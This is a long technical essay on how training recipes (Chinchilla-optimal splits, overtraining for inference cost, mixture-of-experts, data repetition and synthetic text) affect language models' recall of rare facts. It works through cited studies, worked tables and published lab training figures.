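These percentages mainly compare web text with code, so they don't directly measure the distance between the best model for facts and the best model for average loss. When the training mix changed, loss on the web collections rose and fell with loss on the knowledge questions. A developer who validates mostly on web text may therefore already be choosing a model size close to the best one for knowledge questions, in which case the gap could well be smaller than these percentages.

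At the smallest budget, the best sizes across all these tests and mixes ranged from roughly 225 million parameters (about 20 tokens per parameter) to 400 million (about 6 tokens per parameter).

### What a larger model gives up

At a fixed compute budget, a model that is 10% larger trains on 9% fewer tokens, and one that is 50% larger trains on a third fewer. The ratio of tokens to parameters falls faster, by factors of 1.21 and 2.25, because the number of tokens falls while the number of parameters grows.

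The table applies this to Chinchilla's budget, starting from the best split under the corrected formula. The example is a fact that would appear 30 times in the training text at that split. The shorter training sets are assumed to be random samples of the same text.

| Model size | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Exposures to the fact | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
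| Loss-optimal | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 30 | 0 |
| 10% larger | 79 billion | 1.21 trillion | 15 | 27 | 0.0001 |
| 50% larger | 108 billion | 0.89 trillion | 8 | 20 | 0.0016 |
| 4 times as large | 288 billion | 0.33 trillion | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0.020 |
| 10 times as large | 720 billion | 0.13 trillion | 0.2 | 3 | 0.056 |

Making the model 50% larger raises average loss by less than 0.1%. But to recall this fact equally well, the larger model has to learn as much from 20 exposures as the smaller one does from 30. That factor of 1.5 is about as large as the penalty Lu and Zhang measured for 4-bit training on web text.

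A fact with 10,000 exposures can lose a third of them with little effect on recall. This may be why larger models do better on the fairly common facts in quiz questions. The same proportional loss affects recall more for a fact with 30 exposures, and even rarer facts may disappear from the training text. If a fact would appear three times on average, a random sample of documents has a 5% chance of missing it. With a third fewer tokens, the chance rises to about 14%.

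A larger model may still learn more facts overall if it learns enough more from each exposure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 study in which models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts significantly more effectively than models with 1 billion. The exponent of 1.15 that Gu and colleagues measured implies that a 50% larger model would lower the threshold frequency for learning a fact by around 37%. The extra size helps most with facts that a model has seen often but lacks the capacity to store. Neither result shows whether the benefit is large enough to make up for lost exposures when compute is fixed.

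#### A rough estimate from released models

A study of released models gives a way to compare the two effects. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate and relevant the references were. For the 16 models that use all their parameters for every token, they fitted the score with

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

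where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. These two variables explained 60% of the variation in scores.

If S stands for exposures, making a model r times as large at fixed compute adds 1.48 log₁₀ r inside the brackets and subtracts 0.46 log₁₀ r, so the larger model would score higher. Near a score of 0.5, a 50% larger model would gain about 0.045 and a 10% larger one about 0.01.

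But S counts works on a topic, and new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. Smith and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the frequency of an individual fact grows as S^δ, with δ less than 1. The weight on exposures is then 0.46/δ, which exceeds the weight on model size once δ falls below about 0.31. So if a tenfold increase in papers on a topic only doubles the mentions of each fact, the larger model's advantage disappears. Nobody has measured δ for these models. The study is also observational, so differences in training data between models could account for some of the apparent effect of size.

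#### A limit from Gopher

Gopher and Chinchilla show that the advantage of size has a limit. Gopher's proportions were close to the fourth row of the table, and it recalled fewer facts than Chinchilla. The two models' training also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the best size for ordinary factual questions at that budget is unlikely to be four times the loss-optimal size, and even less likely to be ten times.

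The trade-off is less strict in mixture-of-experts models, because their total parameters can grow while the active parameters, and so the compute per token, stay the same. Smith and colleagues found that recall followed the same upward trend when they included these models and counted total parameters. A developer could therefore add capacity without reducing exposures as much, but the model would need more memory.

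### Models trained on nothing but facts

The tenfold figure comes from *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know exactly which facts their models had seen, so they trained them on entries from Google's knowledge graph, a large database of facts, instead of ordinary text. Each entry is a triple of subject, relation and object, much like those in Zhao and colleagues' database. The models had 3 million to 1.61 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

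Each triple appeared once per pass through the data. The smallest dataset, a 1% sample of the graph, had about 6.5 million triples, and models were trained on it for up to 200 passes. The models were then given a subject and a relation and had to supply the object.

Hron and colleagues call a completion a hallucination if it matches none of the objects listed in the training data for that subject and relation. Because the models could not abstain, this corresponds to the error rate defined earlier, not the hallucination rate. The paper's main result covers only facts that appeared word for word in the training data.

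For a fixed dataset, larger models and longer training produced fewer errors. The models needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest error rate. Even after the longest training on the 1% sample, the largest model got about 5% of its training facts wrong. With the same model and number of passes, a larger dataset led to more errors because each new triple was one more fact to memorize.

Part of that 5% came from random sampling. In the main tests, the models drew each token at random according to its probability, so they sometimes produced an unlikely one. Always picking the most probable token cut the error rate on seen facts to about 1.5%, but the models then listed fewer of the correct answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper with many authors.

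Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model could store about 500 bits for each triple in the 1% sample. A triple took up about 13 tokens, and even 13 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would contain only about 195 bits, so half of the 500 bits would still be enough. Larger models may therefore do better here because they learn more from each exposure.

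Training for 20 or more passes also eventually raised the models' error rate on facts they had never seen. No model got that rate below 50%. A model can guess some unseen facts from patterns, such as a person's nationality from their name, and the models seem to have become worse at this as they memorized their training data. Hron and colleagues also trained separate detectors to flag false answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but the detectors were worse at identifying those errors.

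#### How firm the tenfold figure is

Hron and colleagues write that their best models were about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size for the number of tokens they trained on. The factor depends heavily on how many passes over the data one counts. The 1% sample contains roughly 83 million tokens, so 20 passes come to about 1.7 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for that total would have 83 million parameters, and the largest model was 19 times that size. For 200 passes, or about 17 billion tokens, the factor falls to 2. Counting only distinct text would raise it to nearly 400.

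The comparison also doesn't hold compute fixed. The researchers asked how large a model has to be to make few errors on a given dataset, and they note that reaching the target takes several times more compute than the usual recipe. They didn't show that a model ten times larger, trained on a tenth as many tokens, would recall more.

#### Memorizing Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024; a different team from Lu and Zhang) took a similar approach with real facts about companies in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could memorize with at least 95% accuracy. Capacity grew linearly with model size. It also grew with the number of passes over the data, leveling off at about 1,000 passes. Models given fewer than about 35 passes memorized almost nothing to that standard.

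Lu and colleagues found the same linear relation for Wikidata. They extended the line to all 15 billion of its facts to get the estimate mentioned earlier of a trillion parameters and 100 passes, which they called almost implausible in 2024. The parameter count is no longer an obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Smith and colleagues tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total.

If each fact takes 15 tokens, 100 passes over 15 billion facts come to 22.5 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. A model that memorized all of Wikidata would thus have nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Chinchilla, but it would use over 200 times the compute and train on each fact 100 times. Lu and colleagues fixed the number of passes at 100 for this estimate and didn't look for the combination of model size and training length that needs the least compute, so 22 isn't necessarily the best ratio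 for the task.

Their other experiments help explain why counting exposures can overstate how well a model learns a fact. A small model trained only on a set of book authors memorized 76% of them, but its recall of them fell to zero after it trained on the longitudes of companies. Pretraining mixes subjects, so forgetting should be less extreme, but later text could still overwrite a rare fact that appeared only early on. The models also stored a fact and its reverse, such as a company's representative and the representative's company, as if they were unrelated. Two sentences that state the same fact in different directions may therefore provide less repetition than they seem to.

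### Why the estimates are so far apart

The gap between tens of percent and tenfold mostly comes from two differences in method. In ordinary text, a well-known fact appears many times in a single pass, in different wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the capital of the United States might appear 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia and a million times in one pass through a large web crawl. A triple in the knowledge graph appears once per pass, always in the same form. Triples also share little with each other, so learning one hardly helps a model learn another.

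The two studies also set different goals. Roberts and colleagues looked for the lowest point on a curve at fixed compute, where the benefit of more parameters just offsets the harm from fewer tokens. That point may not move far even if the balance is different for facts than for average text. Hron and colleagues set a low error rate as a target and allowed compute to grow until a model reached it. The compute needed rises quickly as the target error rate falls. For example, if the error rate were inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 0.3, halving it would take a model ten times as large, regardless of the best split between parameters and tokens at a given budget.

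The fixed-compute comparison is the relevant evidence on whether compute-optimal recipes sacrifice recall. The knowledge-graph experiments are better evidence of what near-perfect recall would require, which concerns a different objection to current training methods.

### The loss-optimal ratio also moves

The best ratio for loss depends on the training text, so there is no single loss-optimal model to compare with. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, built QualityPajama, 23 datasets made from the same web crawl. Some had duplicates or offensive pages removed, and others had text rewritten by a language model. The researchers trained more than 2,000 models on them and fitted a separate scaling law for each dataset.

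They then extended these laws to the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Between datasets, the best number of parameters differed by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the ratio of the two by up to 182. These values are best for average loss, and the study didn't test factual recall.

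Much of the factor of 182 probably comes from extrapolation. The best ratio grew as C^0.045 on one dataset and as C^0.402 on another, where C is compute. Llama 3.1's compute budget is about 20,000 times what it takes to train the study's largest filtered-data model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 40 billion tokens. Over that range, the difference in exponents alone multiplies the gap between the two ratios by about 34. If those two datasets are the ones furthest apart, their ratios differed by only about a factor of 5 at the largest compute measured.

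The fits are also unstable. In 59% of the pairings of training and test text that Ardalani and colleagues examined, the standard formula put the lowest possible loss close to zero. That would mean a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly, which is impossible. Ardalani and colleagues developed a more stable fit and report that the same broad trends remained. Data quality therefore probably changes the best ratio, but the size of the effect at commercial scale is very uncertain.

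*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains that if every run in a study has about the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the fit can't separate the effects of size and data, because they always grow together. The fit may predict the loss of a larger model at the same ratio quite well but be unreliable at other ratios, which an IsoFLOP curve needs to compare.

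Even a moderate effect of data quality could matter more to a developer than the gap between the best model for facts and the best model for loss. For example, removing duplicates changes the ratio of training tokens to parameters that gives the lowest average loss, and it also reduces how often the text repeats a fact. A ratio chosen for one version of a dataset may therefore be a poor choice for both loss and factual recall on the next version.

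### What can't be extended to frontier models

Chinchilla used about 190 times as much training compute as the largest experiment by Roberts and colleagues, and the largest Llama 3.1 model used over 12,000 times as much. The difference between validation sets shrank from over 30% to over 10% within the range they tested. At larger scale it could level off or disappear, and the advantage of extra parameters for knowledge questions could even reverse.

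That preference may weaken as compute-optimal models grow. In the earlier illustration, a fact becomes worth storing at about 0.4 appearances for a model of Chinchilla's size and data, but at about 1.5 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Capacity is thus scarcer, relative to exposures, in small compute-optimal models. In larger ones, a larger share of the facts they miss should be ones they saw too rarely, and extra parameters would help with those only by making each exposure more effective.

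Meta's Llama 3 team observed that IsoFLOP curves for loss also become flatter as compute grows, so the exact split between parameters and data may matter less for large models. Roberts and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that this might not hold for accuracy. Accuracy often follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls, hardly changing at first and then rising steeply. If large models are on the steep part, a difference in loss too small to notice could still change how many questions they answer correctly.

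The largest models in the experiments on isolated facts are even smaller, at 1.61 billion parameters for Hron and colleagues and 0.5 billion for Lu and colleagues. Extrapolating the results for released models to larger sizes is also risky. On the rarest topic Smith and colleagues tested, preventing school dropout in rural areas, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.43, compared with 0.90 on climate change. They estimate that matching the higher score on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Like the BLOOM forecast of 10¹⁸, this estimate assumes that the training recipe stays the same, and it leaves open whether more exposures would achieve the same score more efficiently.

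Researchers could directly test whether the best model size for a fact seen ten times is above or below the best size for loss. They would plant invented facts at known frequencies in ordinary text, then train models of different sizes at each of several fixed compute budgets. They could use Lu and Zhang's biographies as the facts and follow Roberts and colleagues' design, which has nine budgets.

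## How labs choose model size, data and training length

Few commercial developers use the original compute-optimal recipe. Labs still fit scaling laws to plan their largest models, but most published recipes are far from 20 tokens per parameter, usually because they use much more text. The main reasons are the cost of serving users and the mixture-of-experts design, and a shortage of text may become another. These factors differ in how they affect a model's capacity and how often it sees each fact in training, so they don't all change recall of rare facts in the same direction.

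### Counting the cost of use

The compute-optimal split ignores what happens after training. A popular model may process far more text for its users than it saw in training, and each token it reads or writes takes about 2N operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore add the two costs:

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT,

where T is the number of tokens the model will process in use. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fix the loss and look for the cheapest way to reach it and serve the resulting model.

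A smaller model saves compute on every token served, and more training text can make up for its size. Finding the lowest lifetime compute along a line of equal loss gives the condition

αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β.

The factor in brackets is lifetime compute divided by training compute. It is 1 for a model that nobody uses, which gives the compute-optimal split. If serving takes as much compute as training, the factor is 2, and the best model is smaller and trained longer.

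For example, the best model for Gopher's compute budget under the corrected Chinchilla formula has 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The table compares it with two smaller models trained until the formula predicts the same loss. It assumes that users will run 10 trillion tokens through the model, or 10 billion a day for a little under three years. The last row tracks a fact that appears 30 times in the original training text, assuming that the additional text mentions it at the same rate.

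| | 72 billion parameters | 36 billion | 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.33 trillion | 3.36 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 18 | 93 | 350 |
| Training compute (10²³ FLOPs) | 5.7 | 7.3 | 12.1 |
| Serving compute (10²³ FLOPs) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Lifetime compute (10²³ FLOPs) | 20.1 | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Exposures to the fact | 30 | 76 | 190 |

Halving the model's size raises training compute by 26% but cuts lifetime compute by 28%. The smaller model's lifetime compute falls below the larger model's after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use. The 24-billion-parameter model needs so much extra training that it saves less, and lifetime compute is lowest at about 34 billion parameters.

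Sardana and colleagues give similar examples based on the original Chinchilla constants. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects 2 trillion tokens of use, can save 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. The savings can be larger in money than in operations, because chips often run at about 1% of capacity when generating text and around 50% in training. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model takes only 1.3% more operations than the alternative that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

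To check that small models keep improving with so much text, they trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and at the highest ratios they tried for the others. But when they fitted the standard formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it predicted a faster fall than they observed at higher ratios. So the 24-billion-parameter model in the table would probably need more than 8.4 trillion tokens.

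The two smaller models have the same predicted loss as the first but should differ from it in recall. The 36-billion-parameter model has half the first model's capacity and 2.5 times its exposures. In the earlier illustration of when a fact is worth storing, its break-even point is about 2.4 appearances, compared with 0.4 for the first model. Both break-even points are well below the 10 to 100 exposures that small models needed in web text, so exposures are probably still the tighter limit, and the 36-billion-parameter model should recall more rare facts than the first.

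At 24 billion parameters, the break-even point reaches about 10 appearances, and capacity starts to matter. This suggests that moderate overtraining helps with rare facts and extreme overtraining eventually hurts, though this is an inference from the illustration, not a measurement. Sardana and colleagues included quiz questions in their tests, but their results for individual categories were noisier than the overall average.

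### When a model gets several attempts

Some systems generate many answers to the same question and keep the best. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extend the lifetime argument to this case. They set one budget for training and another for answering. If answering may use C_inf operations per token served, a model can make

k = C_inf/2N

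attempts, so a model half the size gets twice as many. One of their two methods adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla formula, to represent the error that remains after k attempts. The other predicts accuracy directly. They fitted both to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and both gave far smaller models with far more training text than the 20-to-1 rule.

The measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With equal compute for answering, the best overtrained model beat the Chinchilla-style one on all eight tests. One test had 1,000 simple knowledge questions written by other AI models. On that test, an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 14.6%, and a Chinchilla-style model with 901 million scored 5.8%.

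This isn't good evidence that overtraining improves recall. At that answering budget, the smaller model gets about 12 attempts per question, while the larger model gets about one. Depending on how its successes are spread over the questions, the smaller model's accuracy on a single attempt could be between 1.3% and 14.6%, so it may recall more than the larger model or considerably less.

The comparison model is also a poor example of the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. A 901-million-parameter model with a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs can train on about 4.7 billion tokens, or about 5 per parameter. The overtrained model would get about 600 tokens per parameter.

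Extra attempts are most useful when something can check them. A program can run twelve pieces of code and keep the one that passes its tests, but a person who gets twelve different filing deadlines from a chatbot would have to look up the deadline to know which is right. Agreement between attempts helps somewhat, as Kalai and colleagues' consistency check showed, but pass@k counts a question as solved even if eleven of the twelve answers are wrong.

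Among the overtrained models, the one with 84 million parameters did best on the knowledge test, while the one with only 37 million did best on the other three tests written by AI models, which covered arithmetic, causal and spatial reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that the best model size is larger for knowledge than for reasoning, although a single test of very small models is weak support.

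The preference for overtraining weakened slightly after the researchers fine-tuned the models on three of the other tests. They didn't repeat this for the knowledge questions.

### What published recipes show

Meta has trained successive Llama models of similar size on much more data. Sardana and colleagues list 1 trillion training tokens for the first 7-billion-parameter Llama, 2 trillion for its successor and 15 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training data rose from about 140 tokens per parameter to nearly 1,900.

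Meta sized its largest Llama 3 model more traditionally, by fitting a scaling law to small runs and extrapolating it to the full budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. It trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 39 tokens per parameter, which was close to the predicted best split. If the method overestimated the best number of tokens by 60%, as Czech and colleagues calculated, the true best split was closer to 650 billion parameters and 15 tokens per parameter. So even this model may have been somewhat overtrained, though this would have raised its loss only slightly.

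Whether overtraining raised or lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's recall depends on what Meta would have done instead. A model of the same size trained on 160 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, would have had the same capacity but about a ninetieth of the exposures. Compared with that model, overtraining should raise recall until the model reaches its capacity. Gu and colleagues measured such a limit in small models.

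The other alternative is to train a larger model with the same compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best split of that budget is about 81 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens, which would lower the loss by about 0.05. This model would have ten times the capacity, but each fact would appear a tenth as often in its training data. A fact that appears 50 times in 15 trillion tokens is below the smaller model's estimated break-even point of 81 appearances, so the smaller model probably wouldn't learn it. The larger model would have room for the fact but probably wouldn't learn it either, because the fact would appear only five times in its training data.

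For more common facts, the larger model has more capacity, and fixed-compute experiments on quiz questions suggest that it would recall more. Applying those results to a tenfold difference in size is an inference, and the experience with Gopher is a reason not to extend it much further.

#### The trend in tokens per parameter

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year since 2022. It put recent models at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The latest models on its list, from July 2025, are Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 484 tokens per active parameter, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, with 438.

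The growth rate depends on the starting model. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter in March 2022, and the ratio grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year from there to Kimi K2. But other large models of 2022 had far fewer tokens per parameter, about 2 for BLOOM and about 3 for GLM-130B, so part of the steep trend comes from developers who stopped undertraining their models.

The next table adds later models, with figures from Epoch AI's list, DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and a running *synthetic pretraining tracker* of numbers that labs publish. The last two columns show tokens per total parameter and per active parameter.

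| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen3 235B (2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,640 |
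| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 484 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 29 | 950 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |

(The total for Kimi K2.5 includes about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.)

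All the mixture-of-experts models are heavily overtrained relative to their active parameters, but relative to total parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is almost exactly at Chinchilla's ratio and Kimi K2 is below it. Neither count is right for judging whether these models are compute-optimal, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

The ratio also seems to be growing more slowly at some labs. DeepSeek's flagship went from 400 to 670 tokens per active parameter in about a year and a half. That is only about 1.4 times a year, because the company increased the model's active size as well as its data. Moonshot has since moved to a larger design, *Kimi K3*, whose model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, about three times as many of each as its predecessors.

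### Cheap parameters in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on Moonshot's technical report, Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses eight for each token.

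Training compute therefore depends mostly on the number of active parameters. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 6ND rule with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens gives about 10²⁵ FLOPs. A dense model with the same 1.6 trillion total parameters would need about 33 times as much compute, both to train on the same text and to serve each token.

The extra parameters do take up memory. At 4 bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters fill 800 gigabytes, more than any single chip holds, so the developer has to spread the model over many chips and move data between them. A company can divide the cost of this hardware among many users, which isn't an option for someone who wants to run a model on a laptop.

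Moonshot chose its design because, at fixed compute, raising the total number of experts consistently lowered validation loss. Adding experts should also help recall, because it adds capacity without reducing the number of training tokens. Experiments linking recall to total parameters support this, but the size of the benefit in any particular commercial model is an inference.

DeepSeek's two V4 models, Flash and Pro, are the closest thing to a controlled comparison because they were trained on almost the same amount of text. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash, the smaller model, did worse on knowledge tests and attributes this to its "smaller parameter scale". On reasoning tests, Flash got comparable results when it was allowed to reason for longer. If the two models saw broadly the same text, the number of times each saw a fact can't explain the gap in knowledge. The lower score was measured,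 but the explanation is DeepSeek's interpretation. Flash also has about a quarter of Pro's active parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stored capacity from that of the computation done on each token.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tests models' knowledge across academic fields. Mixture-of-experts models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored higher than dense ones with the same number of active parameters. Within the Qwen3.5 generation, a model with 122 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones scored 38.9%, while one with 397 billion total and 17 billion active scored 43.0%. The larger model scored only about four points higher, despite having roughly three times as many total parameters.

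The change between generations was larger for dense models, where a tenfold increase in size added 7.6 points in the Qwen3 family but 14.8 in Qwen3.5. Something other than size therefore made the added parameters more useful. The paper suggests better pretraining data and methods but can't rule out differences in post-training.

Experts may also make exposures harder to count. With eight of 384 experts active, the average expert processes one token in 48. If the router sends every mention of a fact to the same experts, they get all its exposures, but if it sends different wordings to different experts, each gets only some, and a rare fact might be spread too thinly to learn. This is an inference from the design, and the effect could be small, since all tokens pass through the model's shared parts.

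The best ratio of tokens to active parameters for these models is also uncertain. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models to runs with 11 to 70 tokens per active parameter and at most 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained at nearly ten times the highest of those ratios and with about 12,000 times the maximum compute. Sardana and colleagues found that scaling laws fitted to dense models trained at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of additional text. If the same is true of mixture-of-experts models, a law fitted to such runs would overestimate the benefit of very long training.

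### When text is scarce

The 20-to-1 rule assumes that a developer can always find more text. The largest figure in the table, 36 trillion tokens, would be enough at that ratio for a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Below that budget, a lab with a similar collection can follow the rule without repeating text. Labs that overtrain run out of new text at a much smaller compute budget, because they use more text for the same compute.

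A developer who runs out has to enlarge the model or reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, worked out the value of reuse. If U is the amount of distinct text and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the repeated text is worth about as much as

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

tokens of fresh text. Four passes are worth about 3.7 times the original collection, so the repeats lose little. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. They also found that when text is scarce, a developer should increase the number of passes somewhat faster than the number of parameters.

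This formula measures the value of repetition for average loss, which can be quite different from its value for learning a rare fact. Suppose a bridge's opening year appears in only one document. Training for four passes over a collection that includes the document exposes the model to the fact four times, while a single pass over a collection four times as large exposes it only once. Text containing such a fact is scarce however large the web is, so repetition is the only way to add exposures without writing something new.

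The drawback is that repeated text uses the same words each time. Hron and colleagues' models needed 20 or more passes to memorize isolated facts well and eventually got worse at facts they hadn't seen. Labs seem to repeat general text much less than this. The tracker lists 1.5 passes for OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI. At that rate, the model sees a fact that appears in only one document once or twice.

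Some labs add model-written text to their training data. According to the tracker, Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 5.5 trillion were synthetic or rewritten, and Arcee's Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic. Meta used no synthetic tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. Training on a rewritten document shows the model the same facts again in different words, which should improve recall if the rewriting is accurate.

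But the benefit is limited to facts in the documents that developers choose to rewrite. An extreme example is SYNTH, a training set from the French company Pleias. It contains 200 billion tokens generated from 50,000 important Wikipedia articles, or about 4 million tokens per article. A model trained only on SYNTH would see the facts in those articles a huge number of times, but would hardly ever see the opening year of a minor railway bridge unless one of the articles mentioned it. The effect of synthetic data on recall therefore depends on which facts it repeats, and a total token count doesn't show that.

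If a lab instead responds to a shortage of text by training a larger model, capacity rises and the number of exposures to each fact stays the same. That should help recall, or at least not harm it, though the larger model costs more to serve. The previous section's trade-off between parameters and exposures applies only while the lab could use the same compute to train on more text.

### What closed labs disclose

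The most capable commercial models come from companies that publish much less about training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, released the company's pretraining losses. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that this figure includes post-training.

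This limits the product of model size and training data but not their ratio. With 10²⁶ FLOPs, a lab could train 910 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens (20 per parameter) or 100 billion on 167 trillion (nearly 1,700 per parameter). Kaplan's statement is compatible with both, but the first model would need about nine times as much compute per token to run, and the two could differ greatly in recall.

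Outsiders try to narrow the range using prices and hardware. Replying to the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and that the best ratio for a model of that design is around 60 tokens per active parameter. Those figures would imply 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is under Kaplan's limit. Nesov had earlier assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, but revised both numbers after the disclosure. The new figures are therefore rough guesses, not evidence of what Anthropic did.

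Nesov also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining the same model between releases. If so, one version in a series may be near the compute-optimal point and later ones overtrained. Each later version would have the same capacity but more exposures to facts, so it should recall more unless the new text displaced older facts.

Labs also have to decide how much compute to use for post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Labs can evidently gain a lot of capability from reinforcement learning. But it adds no parameters, and training on mathematics and programming problems exposes a model to few rare facts. The expected result, inferred rather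 than measured, is lower recall than if the lab had used the same compute for more pretraining, although reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain or to search.

OpenAI has disclosed pretraining losses too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, gives results for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

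OpenAI measured that loss on held-out text from its own codebase. Loss on code could improve a lot with little or no improvement on rare facts. The compute-optimal model size is also smaller for code than for factual questions, so a lab that sized its models by their loss on code would tend to choose too few parameters for quiz questions, even if it followed the method exactly.

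## Whether models that know more are more reliable

A training recipe that lowers a model's recall doesn't necessarily make the model less reliable. In results from released models, which cover wrong answers as well as right ones, the number of facts a model can state rises steadily with its size. How often it makes something up when it lacks the answer depends much more on how its developer trained it to respond than on its size.

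### How closely recall follows size

The largest study of size and recall is *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026 and later revised. It uses 1,400 questions about facts that a model must have stored because it can't work them out. For some questions, the model must give the year a museum or bridge opened or a journal started. For others, it is given a computer scientist's name and must give that person's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author.

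Bojie Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by giving them to six models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second didn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. A later check removed 89 questions, mostly about people or places that share a name with others, leaving 1,311.

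A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. An earlier version also deducted points for wrong answers, but Bojie Li dropped the deduction after two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, pointed out that its size greatly changed the results for leading models. The score therefore measures only recall, and a refusal counts the same as a wrong answer.

Among 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

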